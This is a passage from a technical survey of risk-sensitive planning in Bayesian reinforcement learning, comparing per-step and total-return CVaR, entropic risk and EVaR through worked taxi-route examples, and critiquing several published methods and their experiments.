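In a recent variant by Song and colleagues, the risk measure in each backup is a posterior quantile. For a single state and action with given next values, setting $\alpha=0.2$ means that the posterior probability of the true average next value being at or below the number used is about 20%. The final value generally can't be read in the same way, as a level that the policy's true expected return falls below with a probability of 20%. The same goes for CVaR.

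Suppose a delivery uses several roads in a row. Each road is either always open, giving a reward of 10, or always closed, giving a reward of 0. The agent believes that each road is closed with probability 0.2. Rewards are not discounted, and the delivery continues along the next road even if a road is closed.

| Number of roads | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| CVaR at 0.2 of the total, roads close independently | 0 | 8 | 62 |
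| CVaR at 0.2 of the total, all roads close together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.2 at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each step, the worst fifth of the posterior is the case where the road is closed, so per-step CVaR counts every road as closed. If the roads close independently, the probability that all ten are closed is about one in ten million. An agent that uses per-step CVaR would prefer a guaranteed reward of 50 to this route, although the route's total-return CVaR is 62 and its mean is 80. This is because the adversary in the dual form gets a new budget of 5 on every road with per-step risk, whereas for the total return it has one budget and can make any combination of closures at most 5 times as likely.

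Applying the risk measure at each step gives exactly the right value when a single fact, such as a strike, closes all the roads together. When the unknowns are separate, their errors would partly cancel, so caution applied at each step compounds too strongly. The Bayesian-risk equation describes a process that draws a separate model at every step, so per-step risk is especially severe there compared with risk measured on the total return.

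One could compensate by using a milder CVaR level at each step. For ten independent roads, applying CVaR at level 0.53 at every step gives the same value as applying CVaR at level 0.2 to the total. But the conversion depends on the number of steps and on how the unknowns are connected, so it must be recalculated for each problem.

Per-step risk can also be less cautious than total-return risk. Consider a taxi at a red light that stays red for another minute with an unknown probability $X$, uniform between 0 and 1. Each minute gives a reward of −1, and $\gamma=0.99$. If the model is static, the CVaR at 0.2 over models is the average of $-1/(1-0.99X)$ for $X$ between 0.8 and 1, which is −15.3. Per-step CVaR replaces $X$ in every minute with 0.9, the average of its worst fifth, which gives only −9.2. The longest waits come from lights that almost never change, and a calculation that redraws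 $X$ every minute can't represent a light that is persistently bad. The version by Lin and colleagues would respond to such a light, since each further red minute shifts its posterior towards high values of $X$.

Lin and colleagues accept measuring risk at each step because this gives time consistency, which means that a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal later. A plan based on the risk of the total return can lack this property. Suppose that a first road pays 100 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, with equal probability. The taxi then chooses between the ring road, which always pays 7, and a new road, which pays 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The worst half of cases are those where the first road is closed. An agent that maximises the CVaR at 0.5 of the total return therefore plans to take the new road in those cases, because its mean is 8. But if the agent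 finds the first road closed and recalculates the CVaR at 0.5 for the remaining return, the new road is worth 6, and the agent switches to the ring road.

The original plan isn't obviously at fault. By the agent's initial standard, keeping to the plan is worth 8 and switching is worth 7. An agent that applies the risk measure at each step avoids the conflict by choosing the ring road from the beginning. Its choices are consistent, but it no longer optimises the objective that the company may have cared about.

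Lin and colleagues derive an inequality in which the cost with a risk measure at each step is at least as high as the cost with a single risk measure, but their next sentence mistakenly states the reverse. The ten-roads example is consistent with the inequality, but the red-light example shows that it doesn't extend to a static model with a posterior that the plan never updates.

### Adjusting the policy directly

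The third approach keeps the static model and the single risk measure, and uses gradient steps to search over policies. For a fixed policy, the agent can estimate risk over models by sampling models from the posterior and applying the risk measure to the policy's expected returns under them. To improve the policy, it needs the gradient of this estimate with respect to the policy's parameters.

For coherent measures the answer comes from the dual form. If $\xi^*(M)$ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of model $M$ under the current policy, then

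$$\nabla\rho_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\big)=\mathbb{E}_M\big[\xi^*(M)\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\big].$$

The adversary's response to a small change in the policy has no first-order effect, because its choice was already optimal. The agent can therefore treat the factors as constants, take the ordinary policy gradient in each model, and average the gradients with the adversary's probabilities. Entropic risk gives the same formula, with factors proportional to $e^{-\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]}$. The choice of measure only changes each model's weight. Option C, whose unfavourable model has a posterior probability of 0.1, illustrates this.

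| Measure over models | Weight of the unfavourable model in the gradient |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 0.15 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | 0.94 |

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis used entropic weights of this kind in 2019, along with a CVaR version. The expected return inside the exponential has to be an average over many simulated episodes in the same model. Using the return of a single episode instead gives an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta G}]$, which includes chance as well as model uncertainty, so the objective becomes marginal risk.

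For small problems, they also propose a form of backward induction that stores a separate value function for every model. In the two-state example, it would store $1/(1-X/2)$ for each $X$ and average only at the end, which gives the correct 1.386. It is still an approximation when there are choices to make, because in every state it picks the action with the best utility under the current posterior and ignores what reaching that state would have revealed about the model.

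The experiments give only weak evidence that the risk parameter works as intended. On a grid with water to avoid, the risk-averse and risk-neutral policies behaved almost identically over about 100 runs, differing slightly in the number of falls. The second experiment used an option whose price doubles or halves at each step, with an unknown probability of rising. The CVaR policy and the policy with the weakest entropic risk aversion (θ = 0.001) were overly cautious, while the policies with θ = 0.01 and 0.1 resembled the one from ordinary policy gradient. The policy should become risk-neutral as θ approaches 0, so the excess caution at the smallest θ suggests that training noise mattered more than the risk parameter.

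Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, maximise the posterior mean return while keeping the entropic risk over models above a threshold. "Soft-robust" methods weigh the possible models instead of planning for the worst one. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for violating the constraint, and the algorithm adjusts it along with the policy. Deriving the gradient from the stated constraint gives a model with expected return $m$ the weight $1+\theta\lambda e^{-\theta m}$. The published formula has a minus sign instead of the plus, which would reward policies for doing badly in bad models, so anyone who implements the method should rederive the gradient.

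Their most informative test is cart-pole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. The dynamics are deterministic, so all the uncertainty is about the model. The soft-robust policy had an average return close to the risk-neutral policy's and less than half its variance. A method averse only to chance had a variance as high as the risk-neutral method's, as expected when there is no chance to avoid. A test with three financial assets is harder to interpret. The soft-robust method avoided the asset with the highest mean (4) and a standard deviation of 6, and chose one with a mean of 3 that never returns less than 1. An agent that knew these distributions and was averse only to model uncertainty would choose the first asset, so the result seems to reflect an aversion to chance.

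Russel and colleagues also argue that the best policy needs no memory, because entropic risk is time-consistent. But that property applies to entropic risk of the return itself. Here the inner layer is an average, and the 2026 theorems exclude entropic risk from the Bellman equation. The casino example is a counterexample. A player who remembers a loss has a higher mean return there than any player without memory, and for small enough θ, entropic risk is so close to the mean that the player with memory still does better.

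Each of these methods handled particular risk measures. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) had already derived gradients for all coherent risk measures, but only for risk from chance. It suggested in its conclusion that the same mathematics might help with errors in the model. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* does this for a posterior over continuous parameters. One of the losses it covers, for imitating an expert, measures how much the states the policy visits differ from those the expert visits.

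With $T$ gradient steps and $r$ sampled models per step, the expected size of the remaining gradient is of the order $T^{-1/2}+r^{-1/2}$. Halving this size takes four times as many steps and four times as many models per step, so 16 times the computation. A gradient of zero guarantees only that no small change improves the policy, and with a fixed posterior a better policy may exist elsewhere.

The main test was Frozen Lake, a benchmark in which an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. The researchers generated 50 data sets of each size and measured each policy's cost under the true model. The table shows the average cost above the optimal policy's 32.50.

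| Method | Excess cost, 5 data points | Excess cost, 50 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies treated as true | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Robust Q-learning, best of three settings | 2.72 | 0.36 |
| Posterior mean | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| CVaR over models at 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| CVaR over models at 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

In this problem, caution about the model lowered even the average cost, so it didn't sacrifice average performance for safety. With 5 data points, the average cost fell from 4.56 to 1.39, and about three quarters of that improvement came from averaging over the posterior instead of trusting a single estimate. The risk measure accounts for the rest, and it makes almost no difference with 50 data points.

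## Optimising against both sources at once

A taxi company that will operate for only one day in unknown traffic can't count on good and bad luck to average out, so its risk measure should cover both chance and uncertainty about the model. It could maximise marginal CVaR, choose entropic risk or EVaR to make planning easier, or use two-layer risk to set its caution about each source separately. Researchers have developed a planning method for each objective, but the methods differ a great deal in what they assume about the unknown model and in how reliably they find the best policy.

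### Why total-return CVaR needs a larger state

Suppose a taxi's first road returns 0 or 3 with equal probability. The taxi then chooses between the ring road, which always returns 7, and a new road, which returns 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. It makes this choice at the same junction whatever the first road returned, so a Markov policy has to choose the same road in both cases. The total return has a CVaR at level 0.5 of 7 if the taxi always takes the ring road, and 6.6 if it always takes the new road.

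A policy that uses the first return to choose the second road can reach 8. After a 3, it takes the ring road, which guarantees a total of 10. It takes the new road after a 0 because a total of 10 is still possible and the road's higher mean justifies the risk. The total is then 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

The best action therefore depends on both the past and the current state. Remembering the whole history would be enough, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Two lines of work replace the history with a single extra number. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed tracking how much the agent still has to earn to reach a target. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the tail level that applies to the rest of the episode. Both methods assume that the agent knows the MDP.

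### A game on the Bayes-adaptive MDP

Rigter and colleagues extend the approach of Chow and colleagues to an unknown model. They turn the dual form of CVaR into a game in which an adversary alters the transition probabilities after each of the agent's actions. The game's state consists of the physical state $s$, the history $h$, which determines the agent's belief, and a number $y$ between 0 and 1, which starts at the tail level $\alpha$. The value of the game satisfies

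$$V(s,h,y)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}\xi(s')\,\bar P(s'\mid s,h,a)\,V\big(s',h',y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big].$$

Here $\bar P$ is the mean transition probability under the current posterior, and $h'$ is the history after the new transition. The adversary chooses the factors $\xi(s')$, each between 0 and $1/y$, so that the altered probabilities still sum to 1. Changing $\bar P$ covers both sources of uncertainty because $\bar P$ combines the agent's beliefs about which model is correct with the randomness of transitions within each model.

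The number $y$ tracks the adversary's remaining budget. If the adversary doubles the probability of a transition, $y$ doubles along that branch, and the cap on the factors it can apply to later probabilities halves. At $y=1$ the adversary has no budget left, and the agent evaluates the rest of the episode by its mean.

The two-trip example from the background section shows how the game works. The central road is either clear all day, for 8 per trip, or blocked all day, for 0, with equal probability, and the ring road always yields 5. At $\alpha=0.8$ the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 1.25. If the agent tries the central road first, the adversary raises the probability of a blocked road from 0.5 to 0.625. The plan's value is then 0.625 × 5 + 0.375 × 16 = 9.125, less than the 10 from taking the ring road twice. The new value of $y$ is 1 if the road is blocked and 0.6 if it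 is clear. Trying the central road first is better only at tail levels above about 0.92, so even mild risk aversion stops this agent from exploring.

Solving the game exactly is impractical for all but tiny problems, because there are too many histories and the adversary can choose from a continuous range of factors. Rigter and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many episodes from the current state and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far. Each simulation works as follows:

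1. At the agent's turn, the search picks the action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried.
2. At the adversary's turn, it picks from a short list of perturbations, preferring low estimated values and again giving credit to those it has seldom tried. The list grows slowly, to about 4 entries after 1,000 visits and 10 after 100,000.
3. To add an entry, the search uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, to the values of the perturbations tried so far. It then adds the one with the lowest predicted value minus twice the prediction's standard deviation.
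4. The search draws the next state from the altered probabilities and updates the posterior. When it reaches a new part of the tree, it finishes the episode with a simple default policy and uses the result to update its estimates.

Rigter and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one. Choosing new perturbations at random gave worse results for the same computation. They also give a proof that Bayesian optimisation eventually finds a nearly optimal perturbation with high probability, but it assumes that every continuous function belongs to the space of smooth functions associated with the Gaussian process. The value of a perturbation often has kinks, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

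### Results in betting and car navigation

In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 in each of six rounds. It gains the amount it bet if it wins and loses that amount otherwise. The return is the money the agent has at the end. The agent doesn't know the probability of winning, but its prior has a mean of 10/11.

In the navigation task, a car crosses a map with four types of road. Highways usually take 1 or 2 units of time per section but occasionally 18, while lanes always take 7 or 8. The car learns about each type as it drives. A slow section of highway raises the estimated probability of another from 17% to 41%. The return is 80 for arriving, minus the travel time.

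Rigter and colleagues tested each policy in 2,000 episodes, drawing the true model from the prior each time. The table shows the CVaR at the level that the method was set to optimise, with the mean return in brackets. The risk-neutral planner uses the same kind of tree search without an adversary.

| Method | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Navigation, α = 0.03 | Navigation, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
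| Tree search on the game | 9.98 (10.00) | 20.09 (46.84) | 23.51 (29.56) | 27.76 (38.33) |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 (27.34) | 19.85 (46.65) | 23.92 (28.97) | 24.70 (49.67) |
| Value iteration, Bayes-adaptive MDP | 10.00 (10.00) | 20.77 (44.15) | not run | not run |
| Value iteration, prior-mean model | 0.00 (15.72) | 19.33 (39.86) | 20.65 (30.13) | 20.42 (36.64) |
| Risk-neutral planner | 0.00 (59.36) | 17.07 (59.36) | 5.56 (50.16) | 21.46 (50.16) |

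Risk aversion substantially lowered the mean return. In the betting game at α = 0.03, the tree search almost never gained or lost anything, which protected its 10 units, but its mean return was about five sixths lower than the risk-neutral planner's. In navigation, the mean return was about 41% lower at the same α. At α = 0.2, it was 21% to 24% lower in both tasks.

The prior-mean model did badly at α = 0.03 in the betting game because it doesn't account for how losses cluster. With the probability of winning fixed at 10/11, the probability of two losses in a row is only 0.8%. For an agent that learns from the first loss, it is 5.0%, which is more than the 3% that the CVaR covers.

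Policy gradient did slightly better than the tree search in navigation at α = 0.03 but much worse at α = 0.2, which Rigter and colleagues attribute to local optima. In the betting game at α = 0.2, the standard errors are about 1, too large to distinguish the four risk-averse methods. The true models were drawn from the planner's own prior, so the experiments don't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

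Computation limits the method to small problems. The tree search took between 18 and 79 seconds per betting episode, compared with 13.5 for the risk-neutral planner, and between 205 and 256 seconds per navigation episode, compared with 74. Policy gradient needed about ten hours of training for navigation, but this training would be done only once. At α = 0.03, the tree search would take the same total time after about 146 navigation episodes. Value iteration on the Bayes-adaptive MDP took nearly two and a half hours for the betting game and was too slow to run on the navigation task.

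The method also rules out complex priors, because the search has to compute a posterior at every new node. Risk-neutral planners can avoid this by drawing one model from the posterior at the start of each simulation and using it throughout. The game doesn't allow this shortcut, because the adversary's permitted changes depend on the mean transition probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) places the method among those suited to small sets of states and actions.

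### A flaw in the game

Rigter and colleagues claim in their Proposition 2 that the value of the game equals the highest CVaR that any policy can reach. They present this as a direct extension of a result by Chow and colleagues, but later work has cast doubt on that earlier result. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 paper by Jia Lin Hau, Erick Delage and others and a 2025 paper by Godbout and Durand showed that the decomposition optimises the wrong objective and fails to recover the best policy.

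The problem also affects Proposition 2, as a small example shows. Half the time, a taxi gets a fixed job that returns 9. The other half, it chooses between the ring road, which returns 7, and the new road, which returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The company maximises CVaR at 0.5. In the game, the agent can base its choice of road on $y$, which tracks the adversary's remaining budget.

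| Plan when the taxi has a choice | Adversary's best reply: y at the choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the ring road | 1 | 7 |
| Always the new road | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| Ring road if y is below 2/3, otherwise the new road | 2/3 | 7.67 |

The game has a value of 7.67, but no real policy has a CVaR above 7.2. If the taxi plans to take the ring road, the adversary does most damage by making the taxi as likely as possible to face the choice of roads. If the taxi plans to take the new road, the adversary makes that choice less likely and concentrates on failures. The third plan responds to whatever the adversary has done, so neither attack works well. In reality there is no adversary to respond to, and the taxi faces the same choice with the same history every time. Choosing a road at random gives a CVaR between 7 and 7.2.

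The probabilities in this example could also describe the agent's beliefs about facts it hasn't yet observed, so the example is a valid Bayes-adaptive MDP. Proposition 2 is therefore false as stated. Its proof treats the agent's policy as a function of the history alone, but the definition of the game also lets the policy depend on $y$. If the agent could use only the history, the two sides would be equal, but the recursion and the tree search both allow different actions for different values of $y$.

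The error is dangerous because the game can overestimate the CVaR the agent will get, and running more simulations doesn't fix this. The error can also lead to a worse choice. At $y=2/3$ the ring road and the new road both have a CVaR of 7, so the agent may take the ring road and end up with 7 instead of 7.2.

This problem doesn't affect Proposition 1, which describes how the adversary divides its budget between models and chance, because the proposition concerns a fixed policy. The experimental results also stand, because they come from actual returns. But they don't show that the tree search was close to optimal, since the value iteration used as the benchmark in the betting game relies on the same decomposition.

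### Keeping track of a target

Bäuerle and Ott's approach avoids this problem. It uses a third formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

$\eta$ is a target for the return, and the formula subtracts $1/\alpha$ times the expected shortfall below that target. Once the target is fixed, the agent only has to minimise an ordinary expectation. It can do this with a Bellman equation if the state includes the return still needed to reach the target. The agent solves this problem for every target and picks the best one.

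In the example with the fixed job, the best target is 9. The ring road falls short of it by 2 half the time, which gives 9 − 1/0.5 = 7. The new road falls short by 9 one time in ten, which gives 9 − 0.9/0.5 = 7.2, the correct optimum. The agent can maximise over the target and the policy in either order and get the same result. The game swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which can change the result.

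The same method works when the model is unknown but static, because a Bayes-adaptive MDP is an ordinary MDP with known transition probabilities. The agent keeps track of its physical state, its belief and the missing amount. This gives the correct marginal CVaR, although the number of possible beliefs still grows quickly.

Muni and colleagues improve the method for infinite-horizon discounted problems with a known MDP. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the reward at every step is zero, and the shortfall matters only at the end. A value function that is zero everywhere therefore also satisfies the Bellman equation, so value iteration stays at zero if it starts there, as most algorithms do. The correct value function decreases without bound as the target rises, so standard theory, which covers bounded functions, does not apply to it.

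Their solution is to reward the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. If an agent with a target of 9 earns 4 and then 7, the first reward counts as 4 and the second as 5, because only 5 is still missing. Later rewards count as 0. With discounting, the missing amount after a reward $r$ becomes $(\eta-r)/\gamma$, and the new Bellman equation is

$$V(s,\eta)=\max_a\Big[\max(\eta,0)-\max(\eta-r,0)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V\Big(s',\frac{\eta-r}{\gamma}\Big)\Big],$$

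where $r$ stands for $r(s,a)$. Each pass of value iteration now multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$ from any bounded starting point. Muni and colleagues also derive a version of Q-learning, which learns action values from experience without a model. One observed transition can update the values for all targets at once, because the agent can calculate how each target would have changed.

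A computer has to round the missing amount to a grid. If the rewards all have the same sign and neighbouring grid points are $\Delta$ apart, the CVaR of the resulting policy is within $\gamma\Delta/((1-\gamma)\alpha)$ of the best possible. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\Delta=0.02$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this bound is 3.6, so small tail levels need a fine grid for the guarantee to be useful.

The main experiment used a small grid with craters, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for a crater. A single run with about 5,000 grid values produced policies for all tail levels between 0.01 and 1. As the level fell, the robot entered fewer craters and eventually switched to a longer route. Value iteration and Q-learning agreed closely except near the switch, at levels between 0.5 and 0.6. These tests didn't include model uncertainty, so the method's performance when the state includes a belief remains unknown.

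### Entropic risk and the posterior-mean model

Hau and colleagues take a shorter route. Their framework, RASR, needs neither an adversary nor a target because it starts from entropic risk, which an agent can calculate in stages. If $Y$ is something the agent learns along the way, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta G}\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta G}\mid Y\big]\Big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad\text{ERM}_\theta(G)=\text{ERM}_\theta\big(\text{ERM}_\theta(G\mid Y)\big).$$

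This is the tower property that made marginal and two-layer entropic risk equal when $Y$ was the model, and it gives a Bellman equation when $Y$ is the next state.

Discounting adds a complication. Since $\text{ERM}_\theta(\gamma V)=\gamma\,\text{ERM}_{\gamma\theta}(V)$, moving the discount factor outside the risk measure makes the measure less cautious. The risk parameter at step $t$ therefore has to be $\theta\gamma^t$, and the Bellman equation becomes

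$$V_t(s)=\max_a\text{ERM}_{\theta\gamma^t}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V_{t+1}(S')\big],$$

where the next state $S'$ follows the posterior-mean transition probabilities.

Consider the central road again, with a posterior mean of 8/13 for clear, 3/13 for slow and 2/13 for jammed. The next states have values of 10, 6 and 0, the immediate reward is −1, and $\gamma=0.9$. At $\theta=0.2$, the agent needs the entropic risk of the next value with a parameter of 0.18:

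$$-\frac{1}{0.18}\log\Big(\frac{8}{13}e^{-1.8}+\frac{3}{13}e^{-1.08}+\frac{2}{13}\Big)\approx6.09.$$

The central road is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 6.09 = 4.48, compared with 5.78 for a risk-neutral agent. The ring road is still worth 5.12, as in the previous section, so the agent takes it. Six steps later, the risk parameter has fallen to 0.106. If the agent then faces the same choice with the same next values, the central road is worth 5.15 and the agent takes it. The best policy thus depends on the time step, but it needs no memory of the past and no randomisation.

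The calculation uses only the posterior mean, so it takes no more computation than ordinary value iteration, but it is valid only when the model is resampled. Suppose option B has a 0.9 probability of always succeeding and a 0.1 probability of always failing, and the agent chooses it for ten undiscounted episodes. With a fresh model in every episode, the entropic risk of the total at $\theta=0.1$ is 84.1. With one static model it is only 23.0, because the agent has a 10% chance of earning nothing. The tower property holds in both cases, but the posterior-mean model treats failures in different episodes as independent, which they are not when the model is static.

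Hau and colleagues say they chose resampled models because these are easier to optimise. Their treatment of infinite-horizon problems is less clear, because it assumes a single transition function for all steps, which seems to describe a static model. However, the result requires only that the distribution of models stay the same, with a new model drawn at each step. For a static model, the agent could apply the same entropic equation to the Bayes-adaptive MDP. This would be exact, but the agent would again have to deal with a large number of beliefs.

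In an endless problem, the agent can't calculate a separate policy for every time step. Hau and colleagues use the fact that the risk parameter shrinks towards zero, and switch to the risk-neutral policy after $T'$ steps. If the rewards have a range of $R$, this loses at most

$$\frac{\theta R^2\gamma^{2T'}}{8(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\theta=0.1$, $R=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, using 34 steps guarantees a loss below 0.1. Switching to an arbitrary policy instead would require at least twice as many steps for the same guarantee.

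### From entropic risk to EVaR

A company may prefer EVaR, whose tail level doesn't depend on the unit of reward. EVaR has no tower property, so its marginal and two-layer versions differ, and Hau and colleagues optimise the marginal one. Its definition already contains a maximum over $\theta$, which the agent can exchange with the maximum over policies:

$$\max_\pi\text{EVaR}_\alpha(G)=\sup_{\theta>0}\Big\{\max_\pi\text{ERM}_\theta(G)+\frac{\log\alpha}{\theta}\Big\}.$$

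The agent solves the entropic problem for many values of $\theta$ and keeps the policy with the highest result. A search that always moves uphill could stop at the wrong value because the expression in braces can have several peaks. Hau and colleagues therefore use a grid with $\theta_k=-\log\alpha/(k\delta)$ and prove that the resulting policy is within $\delta$ of the optimum if the grid has enough points. For $\alpha=0.01$, a reward range of 10, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=1$, the agent must solve 77 problems, including the worst case. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.1 requires about ten times as many.

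The experiments used three small problems with resampled models. The table shows the EVaR of the return at a tail level of 0.01.

| Method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR with EVaR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Entropic risk with constant θ | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Entropic risk over models only | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| CVaR over models only | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| CVaR of the return, posterior-mean model | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
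| Risk-neutral | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

In river-swim, a small amount of model uncertainty has a large effect on the return, and the risk-neutral policy did worst. In the population problem, the models differ a lot, but this hardly affects the return. Methods that guard only against model uncertainty were too cautious there and did worse than the risk-neutral policy. Keeping $\theta$ constant also made the results considerably worse in this problem, which supports using a shrinking risk parameter.

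RASR had an advantage because the table reports exactly the objective it optimises, in environments that match its assumptions. Hau and colleagues report that RASR also did best in river-swim and the population problem when they measured risk with VaR or CVaR. They did not test it with static models, where the posterior-mean calculation can badly underestimate the risk.

### Two layers at every step

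Neither marginal CVaR nor RASR lets a company set different levels of caution for bad luck and bad models. Han and colleagues offer this choice by applying two risk measures in every step of the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \rho^{\text{out}}_M\Big(\rho^{\text{in}}_{s'\mid M}\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)\Big).$$

The inner risk measure is applied over the next state under one model, and the outer measure is applied over the posterior on models. This extends the Bayesian-risk MDP, whose inner measure is the mean. If both measures are coherent, the equation has a unique solution, and value iteration finds it. Like the Bayesian-risk MDP with a fixed posterior, the equation assumes that the model is redrawn from the posterior at each step, and its per-step risk levels don't determine a risk level for the total return.

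The agent estimates the right-hand side by drawing models from the posterior. The five draws from the previous section illustrate the calculation for the central road, with an inner CVaR at 0.5 and an outer CVaR at 0.4.

| Draw | Clear (10) | Slow (6) | Jammed (0) | Mean next value | Inner CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
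| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The outer CVaR averages the two lowest entries in the last column, which gives 3.2, so the central road is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3.2 = 1.88, compared with 4.94 when the inner measure was the mean. Computing CVaR only requires sorting a list at each layer. Other coherent measures require solving a small convex optimisation problem for each draw and another for the outer layer. Han and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the correct value as the number of draws increases.

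The full algorithm alternates between acting and planning. The agent follows its current policy for a while, taking some random actions to explore, then updates the posterior and runs value iteration until the values change by less than a tolerance $\tau$. If the agent can reach every state from every other state and never stops exploring, the posterior converges to the true model, and the computed values end up within $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum for that model. With $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 0.1. In this limit, the outer layer has no effect because no model uncertainty remains, but the inner layer still accounts for the risk from chance.

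Strict tail levels require far more data to guarantee a given accuracy. For Dirichlet posteriors and CVaR in both layers, the main term in the bound on the number of observations is proportional to $1/(\alpha^2\beta^2)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the inner and outer levels. Halving both levels makes this term 16 times as large.

The simplest experiment is a game in which the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and bets on whether the next toss will have more or fewer. A tie loses the bet. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.6. A risk-neutral agent that knows this probability abstains only after 6 heads, while an agent with an inner CVaR at 0.5 abstains after 5, 6 or 7. The outer layer had little effect on how quickly the agent learned, but it reduced the highest cost when Han and colleagues tested the policies with coins that were more or less likely to land heads than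 in training.

They also tested the method on real market data. The agent has sold a one-year call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy the underlying asset at a fixed price. To offset its losses, the agent can hold between 0 and 1 units of that asset. It adjusts this position once a month and updates its beliefs about the price's trend and volatility. The table shows the total losses in yuan for options on two Chinese share indices between June 2023 and June 2024.

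| Strategy | CSI 300 | SSE 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Outer CVaR, inner mean | 401.23 | 189.86 |
| Outer mean, inner mean | 95.62 | 98.95 |
| Black–Scholes delta hedging | 454.86 | 253.25 |

Han and colleagues conclude that their approach hedges better than the standard Black–Scholes strategy, but the experiment gives little support for risk aversion. The risk-neutral version had by far the smallest losses, and no version used a risk measure in both layers. The risk-neutral agent has no reason to hedge. Its trades don't affect the price, so it maximises its mean outcome by holding the full unit when it expects the price to rise and nothing when it expects a fall. Its success may therefore reflect a correct guess about the direction of the market. Two indices from the same country over nearly the same twelve months can't show how often such guesses go wrong. The published cost formula also subtracts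 the payout on the option, which a seller would have to add. This makes no difference to the risk-neutral agent's choices, but it could distort those of the risk-averse agent.

The table below compares the methods, with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $N$ draws from the posterior.

| Method | Objective | Model | Exactness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigter and colleagues | CVaR of the total return | Static | Approximate; the game can overstate the best CVaR | 18 to 256 seconds per episode in small tests; grows exponentially with episode length |
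| Muni and colleagues | CVaR of the total return | Known; static if the state includes the belief | Exact apart from rounding the target | One value per state, action and grid point |
| Hau and colleagues, entropic risk | Entropic risk of the total return | Resampled | Exact for a fixed number of steps | Similar to ordinary value iteration |
| Hau and colleagues, EVaR | Marginal EVaR of the total return | Resampled | Within a chosen error δ | One entropic problem per grid point, 77 in the example |
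| Han and colleagues | Two-layer risk at every step | Resampled | Exact in the limit of many draws | For CVaR, of the order of $\lvert A\rvert N\lvert S\rvert(\lvert S\rvert\log\lvert S\rvert+\log N)$ per pass |

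## Neural-network models and approximate posteriors

The planning methods compared so far mostly store a value for each state on a finite list, but many problems have no such list. In HIV treatment, one of the test problems that Rigter and colleagues use, a patient's state consists of six concentrations of cells and viruses. The agent almost never encounters the same six numbers twice, so nearly every entry in a table of Dirichlet counts would be zero or one. Rigter therefore uses neural networks in the second half of his 2022 thesis.

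A neural network can predict what happens in a new state from what happened in similar ones. The unknowns are then the network's weights, and there are too many to compute their exact posterior. Some researchers approximate it with a simple probability distribution for each weight. Others train several networks and treat them as draws from the posterior. The networks in such an ensemble can predict either the next state or the return.

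### A network with a random input

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, model the environment as

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,z_t;W)+\epsilon_{t+1}.$$

Here $f$ is a neural network with weights $W$, $\epsilon_{t+1}$ is Gaussian noise, and $z_t$ is an extra input that the model draws from a normal distribution at every step. $z_t$ is called a "latent" variable because it does not appear in the data. It lets the network produce distributions of almost any shape. For example, if a taxi's next state depends on a traffic light, the network can learn to treat low values of $z_t$ as red and high values as green. With Gaussian noise alone, it could only predict a wide distribution centred between the two outcomes.

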